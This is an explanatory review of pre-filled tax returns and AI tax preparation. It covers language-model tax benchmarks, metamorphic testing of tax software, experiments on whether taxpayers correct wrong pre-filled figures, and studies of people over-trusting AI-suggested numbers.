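Goodman and colleagues assumed that every report would reach the IRS before it prepared the returns. In Canada, some reports arrived late in 2025. Canadians can load their tax slips, the forms on which employers and banks report income, into their tax software. But the service can use only what the tax agency has on file when they make the request, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Auto-fill my return* page.

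That spring, many slips were missing from the agency's portals, which left returns incomplete. The agency acknowledged in a statement to Global News (2025) that some taxpayers could not yet see certain slips for 2024 as early as in previous years. Memorial University's *Availability of Tax Information in CRA's Portals* (2025) reports that the university uploaded its slips on 24 February, but that employees and retirees were still telling its payroll team on 11 April, less than three weeks before the filing deadline, that theirs did not appear. A spokesperson for the agency told CTV News that the cause was a new validation process, introduced in January to make sure that slips were accurate.

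In September 2025, CPA Canada's *T1 filing season* (2025) reported that accountants were seeing several copies of the same slip for other taxpayers, all marked "Original". Tax professionals quoted in Wealth Professional's *CRA faces mounting pressure* warned that people who relied on auto-fill might leave out income if a slip was missing and pay too much if a slip appeared twice.

A return can omit an item or include it twice even when every figure has been copied correctly. If the bank reports Karin's €210 of interest late, her return can understate her income by €210 even though every figure already in it matches its source. A test that checks only the fields the software has filled would find no errors in that return. The tester also needs a list of everything the return should contain, and has to count an omission or a duplicate as an error.

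### Language models on whole returns

The longest-running public test of tax returns prepared by language models is *TaxCalcBench*. It comes from Column Tax, an American company with its own tax calculation engine, and consists of 51 fictional returns with an expected result for each. In the first round, in July 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81% of the checked lines right but only 32% of the returns entirely right. If each return had 20 checked lines and errors were independent, 81% accuracy per line would leave fewer than 2% of returns correct. The actual share was much higher, which fits the company's explanation that single mistakes often spread to later lines.

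Some of the errors were tiny. For a taxable income of $26,000, one model calculated a tax of $2,789 from the published percentages. The correct answer was $2,792, because Americans with incomes below $100,000 must look up their tax in a table that gives everyone between $26,000 and $26,050 the same amount. When errors of up to $5 were allowed on each line, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct returns rose from 32% to 52%. Strict scoring makes sense for a filing system because the IRS expects the exact figure, but taxpayers have more reason to worry about the 48% of returns that were wrong even with this allowance.

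Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, ran much newer models on TaxCalcBench returns for tax year 2025. They also had a model write a tax program from the official forms and instructions, then used that program to calculate the returns.

| Test and method | Returns entirely right | Lines or cells right |
|---|---|---|
| *TaxCalcBench*, 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro calculates | 32% | 81% |
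| Han and colleagues, 2026: GPT-6 calculates | 38% | 83% |
| GPT-6 calculates with web search | 66% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 calculates with web search | 64% | 89% |
| GPT-6 writes a program in one attempt | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-6 writes a program and repairs it after tests | 100% | 100% |

The newer test was probably harder than the one a year earlier because American tax law had just changed, so the similar results in the first two rows may hide some improvement. For example, the basic cap on the deduction for state and local taxes was now $40,000. Web search raised GPT-6's accuracy per cell by only about five points but its share of correct returns by 28 points. That would make sense if the models had been applying earlier rules, because a few outdated rules could make many returns wrong.

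The gap between calculating returns directly and writing a program to do it is larger still. To repair a program, Han and colleagues ran it on example returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, and compared each cell with the expected value. The model rewrote the code for any cell that disagreed, and they repeated this until everything matched. They then tested the program on the TaxCalcBench returns, which they had not used for the repairs. Their repair method matters less than the decision to write a program, since Claude Opus 5.5 did better with a simpler method (95% of returns against 85%). The number of returns behind each percentage is also a little unclear. The paper mentions 51 test returns, but the percentages for direct calculation fit 50 returns and those for the programs fit 40. This discrepancy is too small to explain the difference between 38% and 100%.

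Both sets of tests give the model all the facts, which real taxpayers rarely do. *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab research group, gives it only part of the taxpayer's information, along with a collection of IRS guidance and an empty return. The model has to ask a simulated taxpayer for anything else it needs. The taxpayer answers only the question asked, so the model won't learn about medical bills unless it asks about them.

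The TaxLab paper, which is still under review, tested models on 55 fictional returns for 2025 that a certified accountant had reviewed. Claude Fable 5.1 got 91.9% of the key fields right and reached the correct final result on 81.8% of returns. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest share of returns with every key field right, at 64.0%. Fable 5.1 must therefore have reached the correct final result despite a wrong key field on at least 17.8% of returns. Such an error doesn't change the tax owed this year, but it can matter later if the software carries the figure forward. The stronger models' mistakes were concentrated in a few areas. For example, Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical and dental deduction was 5.2 times its average. A taxpayer who knew this could check those areas first.

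Journalists have also tested ordinary chatbots. In early 2026 The New York Times gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok eight fictional cases from the training material of TaxSlayer, a tax-filing company. According to *A word to the wise* (2026), The Star's republication of the article, the chatbots missed the correct refund or tax bill by more than $2,000 on average. Landymore's *Tax-Bot Cometh* adds that all four struggled to choose and fill in the right forms. The test measures errors in dollars, which taxpayers can easily understand. But with only eight cases, one or two very bad answers could account for much of the average, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

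The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, audited a chatbot that answers questions about unpaid tax and overdue returns. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) lists 29 responses and 44 keywords or questions for which the chatbot gave too little information or failed to recognise what the taxpayer had typed. TIGTA also found that the IRS had never assessed the accuracy of the service. The chatbot gives preprogrammed answers and fills in no figures, so the audit did not test suggested values, though poor advice can still lead someone to enter a wrong figure.

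### Testing without an answer key

All these scores depend on the expected answers being right, and sometimes they are not. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) re-examined the 300 tax cases in RuleArena, another test for language models. The American form requires taxpayers to enter zero at a certain line when credits exceed the tax, but the program that produced the expected answers carried on with a negative number, so a model that followed the form could be marked wrong. Correcting this changed 27 of the 300 answers, which could raise or lower a model's score by up to nine percentage points.

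The scoring software could also introduce errors because it used the first amount that a model described as owed or overpaid, even if the model later corrected that amount.

Testers usually have no correct figures to compare against for real taxpayers. Working out the correct tax takes an expert, and a company cannot pay one to do so for every combination of income, age and family situation. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids it by checking how two outputs relate to each other, which doesn't require knowing whether either is correct.

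Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, worked with tax experts to turn American tax rules into such relations. One of them concerns age. If two taxpayers are identical except that one is older, the older one's refund must be at least as large. With x and y for the two taxpayers and F for the refund that the software calculates, the relation is:

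if x and y differ only in age, and age(x) ≥ age(y), then F(x) ≥ F(y)

A tester can invent a taxpayer aged 60, run the software, change the age to 70 and run it again. If the refund falls, the software contains a mistake, even though the tester doesn't know the correct refund. A computer can repeat this thousands of times with random incomes and family situations.

The researchers applied 16 relations of this kind to OpenTaxSolver. Several concerned the earned income tax credit, which married couples filing jointly could receive for 2020 only if their income was $56,844 or less. For a couple above that limit, claiming the credit should not change the refund. The 2018 and 2019 versions of the program passed the tests of this rule, but the 2020 version failed every one because it did not properly check the income limit. The researchers then used a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases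 by yes-or-no questions, to help them see when other rules failed. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) treats these results as evidence that the project had not updated its code correctly for new legislation.

Han and colleagues took their example returns from a much earlier version of this same free program. An answer key that comes from software can contain the software's mistakes, which is a good reason to do the final test on returns from elsewhere, as they did.

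A metamorphic test can prove that something is wrong, but passing one does not prove that a figure is right. If the software overstated everyone's tax by $100, older taxpayers' refunds would still be at least as large as younger taxpayers', and the software would pass the age test. A developer could also test inferred inputs this way. Two photographs of Karin's receipt in different light should give the same total, and renaming her business should not change the estimate of her car costs.

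## Whether taxpayers correct wrong pre-filled figures

Suppose Karin earned €38,000, but her wage field shows €37,000 and she files the return without changing it. She may have missed the difference, noticed it but assumed the tax authority knew better, or knowingly left the wrong figure because it lowered her tax. A clearer display might help if she missed the difference, but it would not help if she left the error deliberately.

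Her filed return looks the same in all three cases. Researchers have therefore given people an invented taxpayer's finances and a form to fill in, sometimes with a wrong figure already entered. Because the researchers made up the finances, they know what every field should contain. Most of the pre-filled figures in these experiments represent reported values, and the experiments did not test machine learning.

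### A missing contract and a duplicated one

*Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?* (Fonseca and Grimshaw, 2017) reports the most detailed of these experiments. In early 2015, 554 UK taxpayers from a market research panel, about a third of them self-employed, completed a tax return online. Everyone received the same invented finances: two freelance contracts worth 25,200 and 27,100, rent of 20,000 from a flat, travel costs of 2,500, and letting costs that depended on the roll of a die. These amounts were in experimental currency units worth 50p per thousand. Participants kept what remained after tax and earned £29.62 on average for about 22 minutes' work.

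The tax rate was 40%. If an audit revealed unpaid tax, the participant had to pay it plus a penalty of half that amount. The chance of an audit was 10% for anyone who declared a taxable amount below 22,600, 6.6% from 22,600 up to 45,200, and 3.3% at 45,200 or more. Participants knew only that the chance varied with what they declared and never exceeded 10%. Fonseca and Grimshaw chose these rules so that cheating would pay on average. A participant could gain up to £13.56 by declaring nothing taxable.

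There were seven versions of the form, and each participant saw one. One version was blank. In the others, the field for self-employment income already contained a figure:

- the correct total of both contracts (52,300)
- a total that was too high because it counted the smaller contract twice (77,500)
- a total that was too low because it left out the larger contract (25,200)
- the same low total in three further versions, one with a lock on the field and two with a message

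The form also listed the separate amounts in the authority's database, so anyone who compared them with the invented finances could see which contract was missing or repeated. The instructions warned that pre-filled values might be wrong.

Leaving out the missing contract saved a participant 40% of 27,100 units, or £5.42. For someone who was honest on every other line, it also raised the chance of an audit from 3.3% to 6.6%, and an audit would have cost £8.13 in tax and penalty. The expected gain was therefore

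£5.42 − 0.066 × £8.13 ≈ £4.88

Leaving the duplicate in cost about £5 for certain.

| Version of the form | Returns with every checkable line right | Average taxable amount declared (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 68% | 58,629 |
| Correct figure | 73% | 61,936 |
| Figure too high | 39% | 67,711 |
| Figure too low | 46% | 49,456 |
| Too low, with a locked field | 30% | 44,547 |
| Too low, with a permanent message | 46% | 52,190 |
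| Too low, with a message after a low entry | 57% | 55,660 |

The percentages follow from the article's regression results. They leave out the letting costs, because only the participant knew how the die had landed.

Pre-filling the correct self-employment income raised the share of participants who entered it correctly from 75% on the blank form to 99%. Only one person changed the correct figure, according to an earlier version of the paper (Fonseca and Grimshaw, 2015). But the returns as a whole were not clearly better, since the difference between 68% and 73% could easily be chance. Participants did not finish any faster either.

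When the pre-filled figure was too low, 43 people under-declared. Of these, 27 left the low figure in place, but only 15 of the 27 were honest on the other lines, while the other 12 under-declared there too. Fonseca and Grimshaw conclude that a minority passively accepted the wrong figure and that most under-declaring was an active choice.

The 15 people who left the low figure unchanged and were otherwise honest were a minority of those who under-declared, but they could account for most of the increase that the figure caused. On the blank form, 28% of people under-declared, or about 22 of roughly 80. The low figure added about 20 more. The total therefore includes many people who would have cheated on any form.

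When the figure was too high, 35 people over-declared, 28 of them by leaving it unchanged. A few others also left it but entered large false expenses, which brought their taxable amount back down. The 2015 version reports that about 40% of participants kept the figure that was too high, compared with around a third who kept the one that was too low. Since people had nothing to gain by leaving an error that cost them £5, overlooking or trusting a wrong figure must have been common, and it presumably happened with the low figure too.

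The averages in the table show the same pattern. Leaving out a contract of 27,100 units lowered the average declaration by about 9,200, and repeating one of 25,200 raised it by about 9,100. In both cases, roughly a third of the error remained in the declarations. An authority that made both mistakes equally often would collect almost the same revenue, but many taxpayers would pay the wrong amount. These results are far from the extreme case Goodman and colleagues calculated for the United States, in which taxpayers correct every error that costs them money and no others.

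Real taxpayers might do better than the participants because they often have more than £5 at stake, which gives them a stronger reason to check. But they might also do worse, because the participants had the right figures in front of them and only four fields to fill in, whereas Karin would have to find her payslips first.

### A lock and two messages

Fonseca and Grimshaw tried three ways of dealing with the low figure. The first locked the field, so participants had to tick a box beside it to change the figure and tick the box again to confirm the new amount. With the lock, almost half left the low figure in place, up from around a third, and the share of entirely correct returns fell from 46% to 30%. Those who filed correctly took 56 seconds longer on average.

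A lock could still be useful if it stopped people from replacing correct figures with wrong ones. In this experiment it could have prevented almost no such errors, because only one person changed the correct figure when there was no lock.

Another version displayed a permanent message telling participants that most people in their circumstances entered more than 40,000 and that lower values were more likely to lead to an audit. Participants had to tick a box to continue. The share of correct returns stayed at 46%, and the average declaration rose, but not by enough to rule out chance. Honest participants took over 90 seconds longer than without the message.

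The same message worked better when it appeared only after someone had entered less than 40,000. The average declaration rose from 49,456 to 55,660 units, recovering about two-thirds of the loss caused by the low figure. In the 2015 analysis, the share of people who entered the correct amount in the field itself rose by 20 percentage points, from just over half. The share of returns that were entirely correct rose from 46% to 57%, but this difference could be due to chance. The message may have led some people to cheat by smaller amounts without making them fully honest.

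Participants who filed correctly took 45 seconds longer with this message than without it, yet anyone who entered the full 52,300 at the first attempt never saw it. The extra time probably came from people who first tried to file the low figure and corrected it after seeing the message. They might have overlooked the missing contract, or they might have left it out deliberately and changed their minds when they read about audits. The message drew attention to the field, described what others did and threatened an audit, so the experiment cannot show which part mattered.

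The message also depended on knowledge that a real tax authority would not have. Fonseca and Grimshaw knew that the right figure was 52,300 and the wrong one 25,200, so they could set the threshold between the two figures. An authority would have to guess a plausible minimum for Karin's piano business. If it guessed too low, she could leave out income without seeing the message, and if it guessed too high, she would see the message after an honest entry.

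These results also need replication. The harm from the lock and the gain in correct entries from the triggered message are both only just statistically significant at the 5% level. The experiment had about 80 people per version and made many comparisons between versions, so another experiment could well find smaller effects.

### Confirming that a figure is accurate

A simpler measure is to have people confirm that each amount is right. In *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance*, Van Dijk, Goslinga and colleagues (2020) compared blank returns with returns whose pre-filled figures were correct, too high or too low. They required only some participants to confirm each amount they reported.

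Compliance was highest on correctly pre-filled returns, followed by blank returns, returns with figures that were too high, and returns with figures that were too low. Fonseca and Grimshaw found the opposite order for the last two, with 39% of returns entirely correct when the figure was too high and 46% when it was too low. In both experiments, wrong figures led to worse results than empty fields.

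Van Dijk and colleagues report that having participants tick to confirm the figures raised compliance only when the figures were too high, although the tick could have exposed errors in either direction. If participants had all ticked without looking, compliance would not have risen for figures that were too high either. Most likely, confirmation made some participants look again, and they corrected the errors they found when doing so saved them money.

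This fits with Fonseca and Grimshaw's experiment, in which many participants left a figure that was too high. Many people overlook errors at first, and their interests affect what they do once something makes them look. A tax authority that introduced such a confirmation might therefore protect taxpayers from overpaying without recovering any of the tax lost through figures that are too low.

### Errors on one line, cheating on another

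A pre-filled form also shows taxpayers what the authority knows, and its gaps suggest what the authority may not know. Bruner, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Tax Reporting Behavior*, studied whether this information affects the rest of the return. They recruited 383 students at two American universities to file mock returns over 20 rounds, which yielded 7,457 usable decisions.

Each student had some income that the tax authority knew about and always checked, and some that it could discover only through a full audit. Each could also claim a standard deduction. The pre-filled forms always showed the known income correctly, but a quarter of the time they showed the wrong deduction, either 600 lab dollars instead of 400 or 400 instead of 600. Students knew the correct amount, so they had little reason to trust a wrong figure.

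The tax rate was 50%, and a student caught by an audit had to pay the missing tax plus three times that amount. Students knew the probability of a full audit, which was 10%, 30% or 50%. Hiding a dollar of tax therefore had an expected cost of 40 cents at 10%, $1.20 at 30% and $2 at 50%. A student who cared only about money would have cheated at 10% but not at 30% or 50%, at least when all amounts were certain.

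| Version of the form | Hidden income declared | Deduction claimed | Overall compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 86.1% | 111.2% | 90.4% |
| Pre-filled, deduction correct | 77.2% | 112.5% | 85.6% |
| Pre-filled, deduction too low | 77.1% | 96.4% | 94.3% |
| Pre-filled, deduction too high | 73.0% | 137.9% | 72.6% |

The percentages compare what students reported with the correct amount, so a deduction above 100% means they claimed too much. The worst results came from the form that overstated the deduction. After adjusting for income, audit rates and other differences, Bruner and colleagues estimate that students who received this form left 81 lab dollars (about 11 cents) more tax unpaid than those with a blank form.

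Most of the increase came from hidden income, on which students with this form left 63 lab dollars more tax unpaid. The effect on the deduction itself was 28 lab dollars and could have been due to chance. Even a correct pre-filled form increased the unpaid tax on hidden income by 41 lab dollars. Karin might similarly leave out her piano income if her return lists her wages and bank interest but nothing from pianos.

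Fonseca and Grimshaw did not find that a correct pre-filled figure shifted non-compliance to lines that were not pre-filled. The 2015 version of their paper reports that 84% of participants declared rent correctly on the blank form and 87% did so when the form showed the correct self-employment income. When that figure was too high, significantly fewer participants entered their travel costs correctly than on the blank form, which the researchers describe as a small shift of non-compliance to the other lines. Bruner and colleagues may have got a different result for correct figures because of their instructions. They told students which income was "off the record", and the students could practise hiding it over 20 rounds. Their result may show what people do once they have learned which income the tax authority cannot see.

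Bruner and colleagues recommend that a tax authority err on the side of overstating the tax. That might reduce evasion, but it would also make honest people pay for the authority's mistakes. In Fonseca and Grimshaw's experiment, about 40% of participants did not correct errors that overstated their tax.

### Estimating income that nobody reported

A tax authority could pre-fill an estimate of undocumented income, such as cash tips. Doxey, Lawson and Stinson (2021) tested this in two online experiments in *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance*. Compared with people who completed the return themselves, those given a pre-filled return complied less when it left this income out and more when it included an estimate.

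Ferlazzo (2021), in *Bucknell's Lawson Studies Benefits of Prefilled Federal Tax Returns*, reports that the national sample had more than 1,000 people. *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Decision Reference Points*, a 2018 conference abstract, describes the same pattern in an experiment with 297 experienced taxpayers.

Lawson attributed the effect of the missing income to omission bias, telling Ferlazzo, "People might not be inclined to lie, but they might not correct a lie."

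These estimates are the closest match to suggested values in the research on pre-filled tax forms. No employer or bank had reported the estimated amounts, yet including them led people to declare more. A program that estimated Karin's cash income from the returns of similar piano tuners might have the same effect.

The result does not show that people checked the estimate. Ferlazzo reports that the improvement depended on accurate estimates, and a person who accepts an accurate figure complies whether or not she has checked it. Accepting a wrong estimate unchecked could do harm. If the authority entered €2,000 for Karin's cash income and she had earned €2,600, she would have to report another €600 that it evidently didn't know about. If she had earned only €1,400, she would have to lower the figure by €600 to avoid overpaying, and many of Fonseca and Grimshaw's participants failed to make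 that kind of correction.

In earlier research, people who were due a refund reported differently from people who still owed tax, as though the first group saw a gain and the second a loss. Doxey and colleagues also found that this difference disappeared with pre-filled returns. They suggest that pre-filling gave people a new reference point to compare their result with. If that point is the result already on the form, adding the missing €600 would feel like a loss to Karin, even if she was still due a refund.

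Schwebke, Brink and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-Populated Tax Returns*, tested whether public opinion affects compliance. Participants learned of favourable or unfavourable opinions about the filing system and the IRS, then filed a simulated return using either a pre-filled IRS system or blank IRS tax software. Users of the pre-filled system complied less, but this effect was weaker when opinion of both the system and the IRS was favourable. Failure to notice omissions does not easily explain this result, because a good opinion of the IRS does not make omissions more visible. It may make people more willing to look for them or more reluctant to profit from them.

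### What happened when Finland pre-filled returns

All these participants knew they were in a study and that the finances were not their own. Finland provides evidence from real returns. From 1995 it sent pre-filled returns to a growing share of taxpayers, excluding entrepreneurs. Tax offices used different selection rules in different municipalities, so people with similar finances could receive different forms depending on where they lived. Economists call this a natural experiment because circumstances divided similar people into groups much as a researcher would have.

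Kotakorpi and Laamanen (2016), in *Prefilled Income Tax Returns and Tax Compliance*, used the first three years of the change to compare people who received a pre-filled return for the first time with similar people elsewhere who still had to complete a full one. Taxpayers learned which form they would get only after the tax year had ended, so they could change what they reported but not what they had earned. The analysis covers about 376,000 observations.

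| Item | Pre-filled? | Change in the share of people reporting it | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Yes | None detected | – |
| Mortgage interest deduction, 1997 | Yes | +5.1 points | +24% |
| Other earned income and capital income | No | −1.3 points | −14% |
| Other deductions, such as travel to work | No | −12.6 points | −29% |
| Wealth | No | −3.4 points | −7% |

People reported more of what was on the form and less of everything else. Most items that appeared or disappeared were small. Average deductions that people still had to claim themselves fell by 469 markka, or about €138 in 2013 money.

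Convenience explains this pattern well. People who received a full return had to study the instructions and fill it in, while those who received a pre-filled one did not have to do anything for the authority's version to take effect in mid-June. Claiming a small travel deduction may no longer have been worth an evening spent reading the instructions. Fonseca and Grimshaw's experiment could hardly capture this, since everyone had to submit a form and the form had only four fields, so it may understate how many people leave a real return alone.

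Evasion explains the Finnish results less well. If people had assumed that the tax authority knew only what it had printed, they should have invented more deductions on the empty lines, but they claimed fewer. Fear that it knew much more should have led them to declare more of their other income, but fewer people declared any. Some individuals may have reacted in one of these ways, but neither reaction explains the whole pattern.

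Kotakorpi and Laamanen could not measure compliance, because no audits established what these taxpayers should have reported. A travel deduction that disappears from a return may have been a genuine claim that the taxpayer lost or a false one that she gave up. For deductions, the data also show only what the authority approved, not what people originally claimed. The study covers missing items, like Karin's piano income, but not how people dealt with wrong figures, like a mistake in her wages.

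The study found no effect on total taxable income or on tax paid, but that does not rule out a small one. It estimated that taxable income rose by 324 markka per person, with a margin of error of about 560 markka either way. That range includes no change, but it also includes the possibility that people paid tax on an extra 469 markka because they had stopped claiming deductions.

The mortgage result supports the Danish finding that pre-filling donations doubled the number of people who claimed them. But in Denmark, charities started reporting donations to the tax authority at the same time as it started pre-filling them, so Gillitzer and Skov could not separate the effects of the two changes. In Finland, third parties reported mortgage interest for everyone, whichever form the taxpayer received, so the increase came from printing the figure on the form.

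### Not noticed, trusted or exploited

Both Fonseca and Grimshaw and van Dijk and colleagues compared errors that favoured the taxpayer with errors that did not. This comparison shows whether uncorrected errors could be explained entirely by taxpayers knowingly keeping the ones that benefit them. It does not show whether taxpayers overlooked a wrong figure or trusted it, because either would leave both kinds of error in place.

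Fonseca and Grimshaw found that people who under-declared on the blank form took about 90 seconds longer than honest people, perhaps because they were working out how much to hide. People who under-declared by leaving the low pre-filled figure took 142 seconds on average, about as long as honest people on the blank form. Those who left the high figure took 139 seconds. This suggests that neither group deliberated much, but it doesn't show that they missed the error. Someone who notices a mistake in their favour can also leave it quickly, because that takes less work than inventing a false figure.

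Participants could have gained up to £2 without any risk by claiming to have rolled a six, yet the rolls they reported looked much like those of a fair die. Most people were evidently not trying to get every pound they could. Those who left the low pre-filled figure may still have been dishonest, because under omission bias a person may refuse to invent a die roll but be comfortable with a mistake that somebody else made.

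Participants' own explanations have not settled why they acted as they did. In the 2015 version of the paper, more participants with the low figure admitted deciding to evade, and many more gave ambiguous answers. The 2017 article sorted the answers into different categories and found roughly the same proportions on every version of the form. People who had taken advantage of an error also had reason to answer vaguely.

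Fonseca and Grimshaw doubted that carelessness explained the low figure's effect, because the permanent message with its tick box had made no difference. But that message did not mention the missing contract, and people could tick the box without comparing any numbers. The researchers themselves could not rule out that some people had missed the error, particularly because so many had left a figure that cost them money.

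Trust is the hardest of the three to isolate. Bruner and colleagues came closest to removing it by telling students the correct deduction. Students still claimed less when the pre-filled deduction was too low than when it was correct. This suggests that some people leave an error that costs them money even when they have no reason to believe the figure, but the adjusted effect on the deduction was small enough to be due to chance.

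To measure trust directly, a researcher would have to change how reliable people believe a figure to be while keeping the figure the same. Schwebke and colleagues varied a related factor, the public opinion that participants heard about the IRS and its system. If goodwill had mainly made people believe the form, those who heard favourable opinions should have left more out. They complied better, so goodwill seems to have affected their honesty more than their belief in the form. But a taxpayer can approve of the IRS and still doubt a particular number. Fonseca and Grimshaw did not vary trust in the authority, and they name its effect as a question they could not answer.

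## Whether people check figures suggested by AI

The experiments on tax forms did not involve AI, so they cannot show whether people check a figure less carefully when they believe a model produced it. Researchers have studied that question outside tax. One of their experiments closely resembles Karin's task of deciding whether to approve the figures that software reads from her wage statement.

### Checking figures from company reports

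In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, one at a time, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The table and the rules for reading it were on the same screen, so checking usually meant finding the right row and column and comparing two numbers.

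No AI had actually produced the suggestions. The researchers wrote them by hand and imitated mistakes that language models had made with such tables in earlier work, which let them control where each error appeared. They paid participants £1.95 and varied three things independently, which made eight groups:

- **First suggestions.** The first three were either all right or all wrong, to test whether early impressions affect later checking.
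- **Effort.** Some participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it.
- **Pay.** Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, in which four suggestions were wrong and three were right. Accuracy was the share of the seven that a participant judged correctly. They also measured how often participants undercorrected the wrong suggestions and overcorrected the right ones.

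Neither the first three suggestions nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. But the bonus was worth only 7.5 pence to someone with an average chance of winning it, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of larger stakes.

Participants who had to type a correction rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, than those who only had to reject. The extra effort made them more reluctant to correct anything, but their judgments were no worse overall. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and this small advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

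Neither score is impressive. A participant who accepted everything would have scored 43%, and one who rejected everything would have scored 57%.

How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type:

| Error in the suggestion | Share of participants who caught it | Similar error in Karin's return |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit | 82% | €34 instead of €84 |
| Right number from the wrong row or column | about 77% | The €100 she paid in cash instead of the €84 total |
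| Figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% | Last year's allowance for working at home |

*Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a set of course slides by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), gives an example of the first type of error, a suggestion of 523 where the table has 533. Almost one person in five missed errors of this kind, even with both numbers on the screen.

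Participants also struggled with a table from the phone company BlackBerry. The suggested figure was right, but participants had to know two ways of counting emissions from electricity to recognise this, and only 21% judged it correctly. The table appears to have been one of the three with right suggestions that counted towards the score. If so, it added about 26 percentage points to the average overcorrection rate. It may also help explain why the typing requirement did not reduce accuracy, since a participant who accepted the BlackBerry figure to avoid typing would have been right by accident. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a different report might have been more informative.

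### Attitudes to AI

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation in a seemingly unrelated survey. People with a less favourable view of AI accepted fewer wrong suggestions. They also rejected more correct ones, but were more accurate overall. The link between attitudes and accuracy remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, and they consider attitudes a stronger predictor of performance than demographics.

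The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, as they did the three experimental factors. Sceptical people may also be more careful with numbers, for example. If so, a warning that made everyone more sceptical would not necessarily make them more accurate, and might just lead them to reject more figures, including correct ones.

Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favourable views of AI. That matters for tax software because its users are unlikely to be a random sample either. People who distrust AI may prefer to type in their receipts themselves, leaving more trusting taxpayers to review the software's suggestions.

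The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many mistakes the suggestions caused. Someone who missed a suggested figure that broke the counting rules might have made the same mistake reading the table without a suggestion. The low detection rate for these errors therefore reflects an unknown mix of automation bias and the difficulty of the task itself.

### Does it matter that the figure comes from AI?

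All of Beck and colleagues' participants believed that the suggestions came from AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, varied this belief in an experiment on school grades. They gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, and told some that AI had assigned it and others that a person had. The score was either too harsh or too lenient, depending on the teacher's group, and all the teachers could revise it.

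The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports on a study of 1,300 teachers. The researchers measured a "grading fairness gap", based on how far off the marks remained after teachers revised them. The gap was 22% larger for scores labelled as AI-generated when the original score was too harsh, but the label made no statistically significant difference when the score was too lenient.

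This is better evidence of trust in AI than a high acceptance rate, because the work and the wrong score stayed the same. But Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is broader than the results support, since the difference appeared only for harsh scores. The 22% is a relative increase in the size of the remaining error, not in the number of teachers who left the score unchanged.

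The direction of the error may matter differently in tax. Karin would pay more tax if an error overstated her income, which gives her a reason to challenge a harsh figure. The teachers had no such reason, because leaving a harsh score in place did not lose them any marks. The experiment does show that experts can still give an AI figure too much weight.

### Experts with their own baseline

Results were more favourable in a study of medical specialists. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate in front of them. This let the researchers identify cases in which an expert had been right alone but changed to a wrong answer because of bad advice.

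This happened at a rate of about 7%, although the experts performed better overall with AI. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. The 7% excludes cases in which the expert would have been wrong anyway, so it comes closer to measuring the harm done by the suggestion itself and is not comparable with the share of errors that Beck and colleagues' participants missed.

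Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but the resulting estimates were less accurate. Taxpayers who review a return on the evening of the deadline might show a similar pattern, though their situation is rather different from that of a pathologist with a time limit for each image.

Rosbach and colleagues also describe a measure that would suit predicted amounts, where people may accept part of a suggestion. The weight of advice compares how far someone moved with how far the advice was from her own estimate:

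weight of advice = (final figure − own estimate) / (suggested figure − own estimate)

Suppose Karin thinks €100 of her phone costs were for business, the software suggests €200, and she enters €150. The weight of advice is (150 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the suggestion, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. In their experiment, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's original estimate.

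Tax software usually cannot calculate this weight because it shows the suggestion before the taxpayer has made an estimate. A researcher would have to ask Karin for her estimate first. Asking might improve checking, since she would then notice that the two figures differ.

Other research on expertise is less consistent. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 studies of people using AI for analysis and decisions. Many studies in this field found automation bias, but others found little or none, and they disagreed even about subject experts. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute many of the contradictions to poorly described tasks, artificial settings and too little testing with the systems' intended users. All three criticisms apply to any attempt to predict Karin's behaviour from an experiment on emissions tables.

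### Confidence and explanations

People can feel surer of their answers without checking more. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had 350 people label texts on subjective questions. Suggestions from a language model made them more confident but no faster. Some expense categories also involve judgment, such as how much of a phone bill counts as business. A filer may feel more certain after seeing a suggested category, but that does not show the category is right.

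An explanation from the software can make people worse at catching its errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against source documents. They saw either the whole document, passages a search tool had selected from it, or an explanation written by a language model. Both the passages and the explanations made people more efficient, but those who saw explanations relied more on the AI's answers and were worse at detecting wrong ones.

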